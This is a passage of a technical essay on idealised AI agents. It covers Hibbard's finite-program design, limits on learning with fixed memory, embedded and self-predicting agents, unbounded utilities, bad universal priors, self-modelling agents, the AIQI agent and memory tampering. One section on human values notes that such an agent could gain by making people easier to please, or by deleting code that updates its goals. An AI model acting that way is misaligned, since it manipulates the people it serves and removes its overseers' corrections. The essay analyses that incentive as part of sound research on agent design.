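Hibbard excludes such worlds by requiring a unique essential communicating class. A communicating class is a set of states that can all be reached from one another, and it is essential if the world can never leave it. The world with two rooms has two essential classes. If there is only one, every run ends up in the same set of states, and all the frequencies converge. Hibbard concludes that, among programs that meet this condition, only those with the same long-run frequencies as the true program can keep a lasting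 chance of being the most likely model. He says that the agent's model and the true one will then "behave very similarly".

The condition rules out any world in which an irreversible event can go two different ways, such as a decision that saves or destroys something irreplaceable. It also allows worlds for which the conclusion is very weak. Suppose a machine does many complicated things but eventually breaks down for good and shows only 0s. The broken state is the only essential class, so every such machine has the same long-run frequencies. The result therefore cannot distinguish a program that correctly describes what the machine does before it breaks down from one that gets all of it wrong.

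Hibbard's averages also give equal weight to every possible sequence of actions, as if the agent acted at random. A random agent with two buttons presses each about half of the time, so it collects evidence about both. But an agent that tries to maximise its reward may decide early on that the second button is worthless and never press it again. Two programs that differ only in what the second button does will then keep the same relative scores, and the false one may keep the higher score forever. The result therefore fits a training period with random actions better than a later period in which the agent tries to maximise its reward. Random actions also explore some worlds very slowly. For example, a lock that opens only after one particular sequence of 40 presses of two buttons would take about a trillion random attempts to open.

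### Learning with a fixed memory

The agents so far could store their whole history. An agent with a fixed memory cannot, and this limits its beliefs even in very simple problems. Suppose it watches tosses of a coin that shows heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, both equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the correct odds are 1.5 to the power d, where d is the number of heads minus the number of tails. This difference can grow without limit, but an agent with five memory states can hold at most five different odds. It must assign the same odds to some histories whose correct odds differ, so it cannot condition correctly for long.

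Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, calculated exactly how well such an agent can do. It has m memory states and a fixed rule, possibly with random choices, that determines the next state from the current state and the latest toss. For two equally likely hypotheses, the lowest long-run probability of error is

P* = 1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2)).

Here γ measures how strongly a single observation can distinguish the hypotheses. It is the largest ratio between an observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses, divided by the smallest such ratio. For the two coins, a head gives a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and a tail gives 0.4/0.6 = 0.667, so γ is 2.25. With m = 5, the lowest possible error is 1/(1 + 2.25^2), or about 16.5 per cent, however many tosses the agent sees. Someone who counts the heads in 23 tosses and goes with the majority is wrong slightly less often than the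 best five-state agent is after a billion tosses.

The best design is a counter that rarely leaves its end states. Its five states stand in a row, and the agent moves one place to the right after a head and one to the left after a tail. If the agent stays put whenever a toss would move it off the row, and guesses when it is in the middle, its error is about 27 per cent. Hellman and Cover add a rule that when a toss would move the agent away from an end, it moves only with a small probability δ. It then spends nearly all its time at the two ends, and with the 0.6 coin it spends about five times (1.5^4) as long at the right end as at the left. As δ shrinks, the error approaches the minimum of 16.5 per cent without reaching it.

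Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, explain why no rule can do better. For each state, compare the long-run share of time that the agent spends there under one hypothesis with the share under the other. If one puts the states in order of this ratio, it can grow by a factor of at most γ from one state to the next. Over five states, it can therefore grow by at most γ^4, or about 25.6. If the agent is wrong with probability α under one hypothesis and β under the other, it follows that

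αβ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − β) / γ^(m−1).

With equal errors, this gives the 16.5 per cent figure. The table shows how the minimum changes with the amount of memory and the difference between the coins.

| Memory states | Coins with biases 0.6 and 0.4 | Coins with biases 0.51 and 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (1 bit) | 40% | 49% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 46% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 41% |
| 32 (5 bits) | 0.0003% | 22% |
| 1,024 (10 bits) | About 10^-180 | About 2 × 10^-18 |

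Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, so the minimum error soon becomes negligible and this particular limit has no practical importance for any real computer. The limit also assumes an endless series of tosses and an agent that does not know how many it has seen. Berg and colleagues report that, with an external clock, three states are enough to make the error as small as one likes. A clock that runs forever would need unlimited memory, but one that counts the 3 × 10^62 time steps in Hibbard's trillion years needs only about 208 bits.

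The sticky counter depends on random choices. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that for any number of memory states, there are problems in which every agent with that many states and no random choices does hardly better than guessing, while an agent with two states and random choices is almost always right. This supports Hibbard's decision to give his programs a source of random numbers.

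Memory matters far more when there are many hypotheses. Suppose the world contains a secret string of d bits. In each cycle, the agent sees a random string of d bits and one more bit, which indicates whether the number of places where both strings have a 1 is odd or even. Each cycle therefore gives the agent one linear equation about the secret. An agent that stores slightly more than d equations can solve them as an ordinary system of linear equations. Ran Raz proved, as Berg and colleagues describe, that an agent with less than d^2/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(d/25) cycles to find the secret.

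For a secret of 10,000 bits, storing the equations takes about 12.5 megabytes, which a phone can easily hold. An agent with less than half a megabyte would need at least 2^400 cycles, or about 10^120. The secret itself would fit into its memory 400 times over, and a short finite program describes the whole world, but the agent lacks the space to keep its evidence until it has enough to use.

*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) studies an agent with little memory against an adversary that can see that memory. The adversary picks a new coin for every toss, after looking at all past tosses and every memory state the agent has been in. Suppose it must choose biases between 0.6 and 0.7 under the first hypothesis and between 0.3 and 0.4 under the second. By the paper's theorem, the lowest possible error with five states is still 16.5 per cent, because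 the adversary can do no better than to always use 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.4 under the second. A world that reacts to the agent's memory therefore doesn't by itself make the task harder, as long as the hypotheses cover everything the world can do.

### An agent inside its world

That last condition usually fails for an agent that is part of its world, as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out in their essay *Embedded Agency* (2019). AIXI resembles someone playing a video game. It stands outside the game, affects it only through the controls, and can be far larger than the game. A real agent is made of the same material as its surroundings and is smaller than the world it has to understand, so it cannot hold an exact model of that world.

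The bounds on the mixture's errors, like those for the most likely model, assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that the true environment belongs to the agent's hypothesis class. Suppose one of the agent's programs described the whole world, including the agent's own hardware. The program would have to declare more memory than the agent has, because it must represent the agent's memory and everything else as well, so the agent could not run it in full. The program's text might still be short enough to store, just as a few laws of physics may describe a vast universe, but the agent could not work out what the program predicts.

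An agent that lacks the true hypothesis can condition perfectly and still reach absurd beliefs. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only the biases 0.6 and 0.4. Its odds for 0.6 over 0.4 are still 1.5 to the power of heads minus tails. After 10,000 tosses, that difference is typically around 100 either way, so the agent gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1 in favour of one of its false hypotheses. The lead keeps switching between heads and tails forever, so the agent keeps swinging from near certainty in one hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

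Because of dominance, the agent's predictions degrade much less than its beliefs. It loses about 1.03 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for an agent that knows the coin is fair. But its false certainty could do serious harm if its goals depend on which hypothesis is true, as they do in Hibbard's design.

Other agents make the problem worse. Suppose two agents play a game against each other, and each has a list of policies that the other might follow. Each calculates its best policy, given its beliefs about the other, but this policy may not be on the other's list. Adding it changes the other agent's beliefs, which may change that agent's best policy to one that is missing from the first agent's list. Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other players actually do. The two agents need a pair of lists that already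 contain the best policies of agents who use those lists.

### A predictor that can predict itself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution for agents that are part of their world. AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its own actions as free choices, whereas the agent in this paper predicts both. Each of its hypotheses, called a universe, describes both the environment and the agent's own policy. The agent starts with a prior over universes and conditions on everything that happens, including its own actions.

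This makes an agent's own behaviour evidence about others. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.8 to universes in which another agent runs the same program and so makes the same choice, and 0.2 to universes in which the other agent tosses a coin. If it cooperates, it should expect the other to cooperate with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Meulemans and colleagues show that a prior that favours short programs is enough to create this link. Two unrelated agents with programs of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one agent take little more than 1,000, so a universe with copies has a far higher prior weight.

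A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions for the entire future converge to the true probabilities if its prior gives the true universe positive weight. The theorem does not assume that the world's behaviour stays the same over time, so it also covers worlds in which other agents are learning. The difficulty is finding a prior that gives positive weight to universes containing agents that use that same prior.

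Coherence is hard to keep when an agent's actions depend on predictions of those actions. Suppose an agent presses the left button if its predictor gives "left" a probability below one half, and the right button if the probability is above one half. Any such prediction makes itself wrong. The predictor can be consistent only if it gives exactly one half and the agent then chooses at random. Researchers had earlier extended AIXI with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. These oracles can answer at random when a definite answer would make itself false. Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that it exists.

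The predictor is uncomputable, like AIXI's mixture, because its prior covers every computable universe, so no computer could run the agent, even with unlimited time and memory. Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as idealisations. They see a resemblance to current AI agents built on foundation models, which also use one model to predict both actions and percepts. However, the hypotheses of a fixed-size model are not guaranteed to include the true universe.

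Hibbard's restriction to finite programs does not provide a version that needs less computation, because a mixture over all machines up to a given size is too large to fit inside any world it covers. Logical induction is computable and lets a reasoner form beliefs about its own future beliefs, but its beliefs at any given time may still contradict each other.

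## Can a bounded agent choose well, including about its own growth?

Coherent beliefs help an agent only if it can turn them into good actions. If the agent has a finite lifetime and finitely many possible actions and observations, a best policy always exists, because a policy is a table that lists an action for every history, and there are only finitely many such tables.

With an endless future, there may be no best policy, as with Hutter's worker who never takes a holiday. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which the total reward never exceeds 1. The agent receives a reward only the first time it presses a button. Pressing it in cycle t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, so waiting one more cycle always gives a larger reward.

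Limiting the world's memory does not solve this problem. Suppose a machine becomes ready with probability one half in each cycle, but the agent cannot see when this happens. Pressing the button gives a reward of 1 if the machine is ready and 0 otherwise. After t cycles the machine is ready with probability 1 − 2^-t, so waiting is again always better, and the world's program needs only two bits of memory. A finite lifetime does help, as does a continuous utility function, for which Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists. Continuity means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Bounded rewards with a suitable discount have this property.

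### When expected utility is infinite

With an infinite class of environments, even a single policy may have no finite expected utility. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers utility functions that depend on the agent's perceptions and have no upper limit. If the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, then under mild further assumptions the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility function also has no lower limit, the expected utility is always undefined.

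The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs in a list prints. For any computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. For each program that prints a number, de Blanc constructs an environment that fits the history so far and then delivers at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments shrink at a computable rate, while their utilities grow like B, so infinitely many of them each add at least 1 to the expected utility, and the sum diverges.

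De Blanc's simplest solution is to bound the utility function. The earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows that for computable utility functions, expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded. De Blanc also suggests using a smaller class of environments, but Hibbard's class is not small enough for expected utilities to converge. Suppose utility is the number of 1s the agent sees before the first 0. A finite program with a k-bit counter can show 2^k ones and then a 0. Specifying k takes roughly 2 log2(k) bits, so the program's weight falls only like 1/k^2, while its utility doubles with each bit added to the counter.

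A single memory limit for all programs would exclude the larger counters, but it would still allow a program that tosses a fair coin in every cycle. If n heads before the first tail are worth 2^n, each n adds 2^n × 2^-(n+1), or one half, to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Hibbard's agent avoids this infinite total because its utilities lie between 0 and 1 and it discounts later ones. Its finite lifetime would also be enough. AIXI can also have bounded rewards and a discount, so it does not need finite programs to keep its expected utility finite.

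Hibbard's rule on loops does remove a different difficulty. AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can filter them all out. Giving AIXI a general utility function therefore requires deciding whether such a stop means that the agent dies or only that the program no longer predicts anything. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per cycle. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the program stops before giving the reward. Rewards in cycle t are weighted by 2^-t. If stopping means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If stopping means only that the program makes no further predictions, a pessimistic agent assumes the lowest possible reward from then on, which is 1 per cycle here. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3,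 so the agent prefers it. Hibbard's programs always produce the next observation, so a world in which the agent can die must include death as an explicit state, which the utility function can evaluate.

### What an exact plan costs

With 4 actions, 16 observations and 10 cycles, the agent may have to choose an action after any of about 73 billion sequences of observations. The number of possible policies has about 44 billion digits. The value equations avoid comparing whole policies by working backwards from the end, but the tree still has 64^10 branches, or about 10^18. A computer that checks 10^18 branches per second would need about a second for this plan and 39 years for a plan of 15 cycles. Planning by sampling makes longer plans feasible, but the results are only estimates.

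### Why an agent may never find out

An agent that is certain of its model sees no benefit in exploring. Suppose it has ten cycles left and two levers. One always pays 0.6. The other either pays 1 every time, with probability 0.3, or never pays, with probability 0.7. An agent that uses a mixture of models can try the uncertain lever once and then keep to the better one, for an expected total of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 × 0.6 = 6.78. Hibbard's agent is sure that the uncertain lever pays nothing, so it pulls the safe lever all ten times, earns 6, and never learns whether the other lever pays.

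For the training period, Hibbard suggests a utility function from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, −ρ(h), which makes the agent prefer histories it considers improbable. This works well when ρ is a mixture of programs, because an improbable observation usually rules out many of them, but it works badly when ρ comes from a single program. If that program predicts with certainty what both levers will do, both get the same score, so the agent has no reason to try the one whose result is actually uncertain. If the program predicts random noise from some other source, the agent will prefer to watch the noise.

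AIXI plans to gain information, but its prior can still prevent it from exploring. In prediction, the choice of universal machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that no such bound holds for AIXI's actions. For any computable policy π, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, the agent is in what they call "hell", where the reward is 0 forever.

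The prior then gives this environment 1/ε times the weight of the usual mixture, for some small number ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent considers hell 99 per cent likely if it disobeys. This environment and the usual mixture predict the same percepts while the agent obeys, so obeying never changes that probability. On a scale from 0 to 1, disobeying is worth at most 0.0099, so AIXI will follow π whenever it expects π to earn more than 0.01. For example, it would accept an average of 0.02 for the rest of its life without testing whether another action earns 1.

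It follows that for any computable policy, some universal machine makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well or as badly as that policy in every environment. If the agent's lifetime is finite, the policy need not be computable. For a lifetime of m cycles, Leike and Hutter also construct a machine that makes all policies equally good. It reads m extra bits before each program and uses them to flip the agent's actions. Since every string of extra bits is equally likely, the agent's choices don't change its expected reward. They admit that this machine is unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one. Adding an exploration component would reduce the problem.

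With finite programs, the choice of language can still make an agent follow an arbitrary policy π, provided π needs only fixed memory. Suppose that a 0 before a program q means "run q, but make everything worthless once the agent departs from π", while ten 1s mean "run q as it is". Both versions are finite programs, and they fit the history equally well as long as the agent has followed π. The punishing version is nine bits shorter, so a mixture gives it 512 times the weight, and departing from π is worth at most 1/513 of the maximum. Hibbard's agent does worse because it uses only its most likely model, which is always a punishing one. It therefore expects nothing from departing and follows π as long as π is worth anything.

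### Why an agent cannot simulate a better version of itself

A bounded agent can only approximate its model and its plans. More computing power would make both more accurate, so an agent that chooses well should sometimes try to get more of it. But the agent cannot use Hibbard's planning equations to judge the value of doing so. The equations assume that the agent will take the best action in every future cycle, so a faster computer appears to add nothing. They also use the present model for the whole future, so they cannot represent a more accurate model, new sensors or new kinds of action. Hardware damage causes the same problem, because the equations assume that a damaged agent will still choose perfectly.

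As Hibbard says, an agent cannot use limited resources to compute what it would compute with greater ones, such as better hardware. Suppose a chess program has one second per move and considers buying a computer that is 100 times as fast. To find out which move the faster computer would choose in a given position, it would have to compute for 100 seconds. To estimate how many more games it would win, it would have to do this for many positions, and it does not have time for that while playing.

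### The self-modelling agent

Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn from what its own past actions turned out to be worth. At time t, it looks back at each earlier cycle i and calculates an observed value:

ov(i) = [the sum, over all cycles j from i to t, of γ^(j−i) × u(h_j)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

Here h_j is the history up to cycle j, u is the utility function and γ is the discount. The agent rounds the result to one of a finite set R of numbers. If γ is 0.5 and the utilities in three cycles were 1, 0 and 1, the observed values are:

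| Action in cycle | Discounted sum of utilities | Divisor | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.875 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Without the divisor, recent actions would get lower values only because their consequences had had less time to add up. A utility of 1 in every cycle forever would add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2. The division scales each sum up to what it would be if later utilities continued at the same weighted average. The action in cycle 3 therefore gets the highest possible value, 2, from a single utility. If the next utility is 0, its value falls to 1/0.75, or 1.33.

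The agent adds the observed value for each cycle to that cycle's observation, which gives an expanded history h′. It then looks for the most likely model of this history, λ(h′), by the same rule as before. This program has to predict both the world and the agent's returns. To choose its next action, the agent asks the program what observed value each action a is likely to have:

v(ha) = the sum, over all values r in R, of ρ(ov = r | h′a) × r

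The agent takes the action with the largest v(ha). It doesn't evaluate a tree of possible futures, so with 4 actions and 256 possible values it needs only 1,024 probabilities. A real agent would still have to approximate the search for the model.

The agent can now evaluate better hardware without simulating it. Hibbard compares this to Diogo Ferreira's finding that a chess program's playing strength is roughly a function of how many moves ahead it searches, so one can predict how strong a program with a deeper search will be before building it. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, described the idea similarly in an email exchange with Hibbard (2015). If an agent's average score has risen after every upgrade, even a model far too small to simulate the real world can predict that the next upgrade will raise it again.

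This argument is convincing for gradual growth, but the agent needs past upgrades to learn from, or at least similar experiences, such as periods when another program slowed it down. It cannot learn this way that an action would destroy it, because no such action appears in its history. The trend may also end. For example, three upgrades that each raised the average utility by 0.1 suggest that a fourth will too, but it cannot if the average is already 0.95.

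Because Hibbard defines the agent's goals in terms of its learned model, the design is circular. The observed values depend on the utilities, the utilities depend on the model, and the model depends on the observed values. He avoids this by calculating utilities with the model from an earlier time step, such as the previous one. As a result, the agent's goals are based on a slightly outdated model.

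### Random choices and changing people

In his book, Hibbard revises the design to handle opponents that can predict the agent. His example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who can predict the other's choices always wins. In his experiments, each player predicted the other with a lookup table that grew after a win and shrank after a loss. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. The contest became stable when the players made random choices more often.

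The revised agent has an extra action, "choose at random". The history it uses to learn values records that it chose at random but not which action resulted, so it learns a separate value for random choice. In matching pennies against a perfect predictor, heads and tails would both have a value near 0, while choosing at random would win half the games. The history it uses to model the environment includes the actual action, because the environment responds to that.

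The revision also allows the sets of actions and observations to grow, and it changes how the agent follows human values. Hibbard's agent judges the results of each action by the values people held just before that action. If the same results would score higher under people's later values, the agent records a value of zero for the action. An agent that judged outcomes by people's latest values could gain by making people easier to please. If it used values from a fixed date, and its program was supposed to move that date forward, it would have a reason to delete that part of the program.

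Hibbard offers three versions of this check. The strictest allows no increase in the score at any later time, while the other two use the average change and the trend. Suppose the same results score 0.5 under the values held before an action, 0.7 under the values held one cycle later, and 0.3 under the values held two cycles later. The action fails the strictest check but passes the other two, because the average change is zero and the trend is downward. Hibbard argues that the agent will learn the whole procedure, including the updates, and so will have no reason to remove them. But the check would also penalise teaching people to enjoy music, since they would then value the same concerts more.

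### A similar agent with a proof

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines a universal agent, AIQI, that also chooses by predicting its own returns, and proves that it eventually does almost as well as possible. AIQI predicts the discounted reward over the next H cycles, scaled between 0 and 1 and rounded down to one of M levels. It uses a mixture of predictors, whereas Hibbard uses one program. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return, but picks one at random in a small fraction τ of cycles.

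The full return for an action is not available until H cycles have passed. Hibbard scales up the partial sum in the meantime, whereas AIQI waits. It adds returns to the history only every N cycles and rotates through N mixtures. With H = 3 and N = 5, the mixture for cycle 15 uses the returns for cycles 5 and 10. The return for cycle 10 depends on the rewards in cycles 10, 11 and 12, which the agent has seen by cycle 15.

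The theorem states that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable value, with probability 1. For a discount of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the conditions allow random actions in at most one cycle in 1,000 and require at least 1,000 levels for the return, a horizon of 66 cycles and 104 mixtures. Kim and Lee cite an earlier result that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can give this guarantee in general for ε below one quarter, so some randomness is necessary.

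The theorem does not give a time by which this happens. Its proof must cover plans nearly 40 cycles long that the agent might try only by accident. With four actions and the settings above, the proof applies only once the predictions are within about 10^-141 of the true probabilities. AIQI may do well much sooner, but the proof does not show this.

Hibbard's finite setting has finitely many actions and observations, utilities between 0 and 1, and programs that can use random numbers, so it could meet all the conditions except the grain of truth. That condition requires AIQI's mixtures to include a predictor that gives the true probabilities of AIQI's own returns, which depend on its choices and therefore on the mixtures. Kim and Lee meet it with reflective oracles, which no computer can provide. A mixture over all finite programs is not a finite program, so an agent that uses such a mixture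 may behave in a way that no finite program can describe. If the agent's choices eventually settled into a simple pattern, some finite program could predict the returns, but one would first have to prove that the choices settle.

AIQI can also fail when another policy produced its history. Suppose an agent can either take a sure reward of 0.6 or go through a door to a room with two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other nothing. If the earlier policy pressed the buttons at random, the door has an average return of 0.5, so an agent that learns only returns takes the 0.6. AIXI would work out that it could go through the door and press the right button. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks this ability in general. Hibbard's agent has a similar weakness. It learns from the returns of its weaker past self, so it may undervalue an option that only its improved version could use well.

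### Memory that the environment can alter

All these agents rely on an accurate record of the past. Orseau and Ring point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real agent's memory is part of the world, so the world can change it. A deterministic agent can detect some changes by replaying the observations in its memory and checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions. But an environment can repeatedly let the agent act for ten cycles, delete the last five from its memory and alter the last remaining observation. The record always looks consistent, even though half of the agent's history is missing.

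A reliable clock would reveal the missing cycles, but it would not expose every forged history. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that a reward-seeking agent eventually becomes predictable in some environments. Such an environment can then write a false history of the right length, with exactly the actions the agent would have taken. A knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool because its actions don't stay predictable.

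Hibbard proposes a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change. It would hold the key for an authentication code, a short string that the agent computes from the key and the contents of its main memory. Without the key, nobody can alter the contents and produce a matching code in a realistic amount of time. The environment could still restore old contents together with their old code, so the secure memory would also need a counter. Even then, the agent could detect damage but not repair it, and it would still have to protect the secure memory.

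In some worlds with unreliable memory, an agent must act at random to get any reward. Orseau and Ring describe a world that records the agent's action in cycle 2 and afterwards gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something else. After each unrewarded action, it resets the agent's memory to its state in cycle 2, so a deterministic agent repeats the same action forever and gets no reward. They state that an agent choosing uniformly among |A| actions averages 1/|A|, and Hibbard repeats this figure. But Orseau and Ring's construction gives 1 − 1/|A|, the probability that a random action differs from the recorded one, which is 0.75 with four actions.

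An agent can do even better by choosing randomly only after unrewarded actions. Suppose it takes action x with probability 0.99 and y with probability 0.01 after an unrewarded action, and always takes y after a rewarded one. The world has most likely recorded x, so the agent eventually tries y, is rewarded and keeps taking y. Its long-run average reward is about 0.995. Lowering the probability of y to 0.001 raises the average to 0.9995, but lowering it to zero makes the average zero. This world therefore has no best policy when the agent's future is endless, though it has one that uses random choices when the agent's lifetime is finite. The program for this world needs only a few bits of memory, so it belongs to Hibbard's class.

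An agent that knows its memory may be false has to guess how it reached its present state. That depends on its past actions, which depended on what it then expected to do next. Orseau and Ring stop this regress by treating all past action sequences of the same length as equally likely. If a world copies the agent's ten most recent choices between two actions into the agent's memory, any particular record has a probability of 1 in 1,024 in cycle 10. The agent doesn't know which cycle it is in, so Orseau and Ring also assign a probability to each cycle. They favour earlier cycles, because equal probabilities over an endless series cannot add up to 1. An agent with a finite lifetime could treat all cycles as equally likely, but Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no uniquely correct choice.

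In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the environment computes the whole agent and can change both its program and its memory. The best agent is the initial program, within a length limit, with the highest expected utility over everything the world will turn it into. This definition covers upgrades, damage and death without assuming anything about the agent's future form. But Hibbard objects that it does not explain how to calculate the probabilities of these changes from the agent's observations. Finding the best initial program would already require knowing how the world affects the programs inside it.
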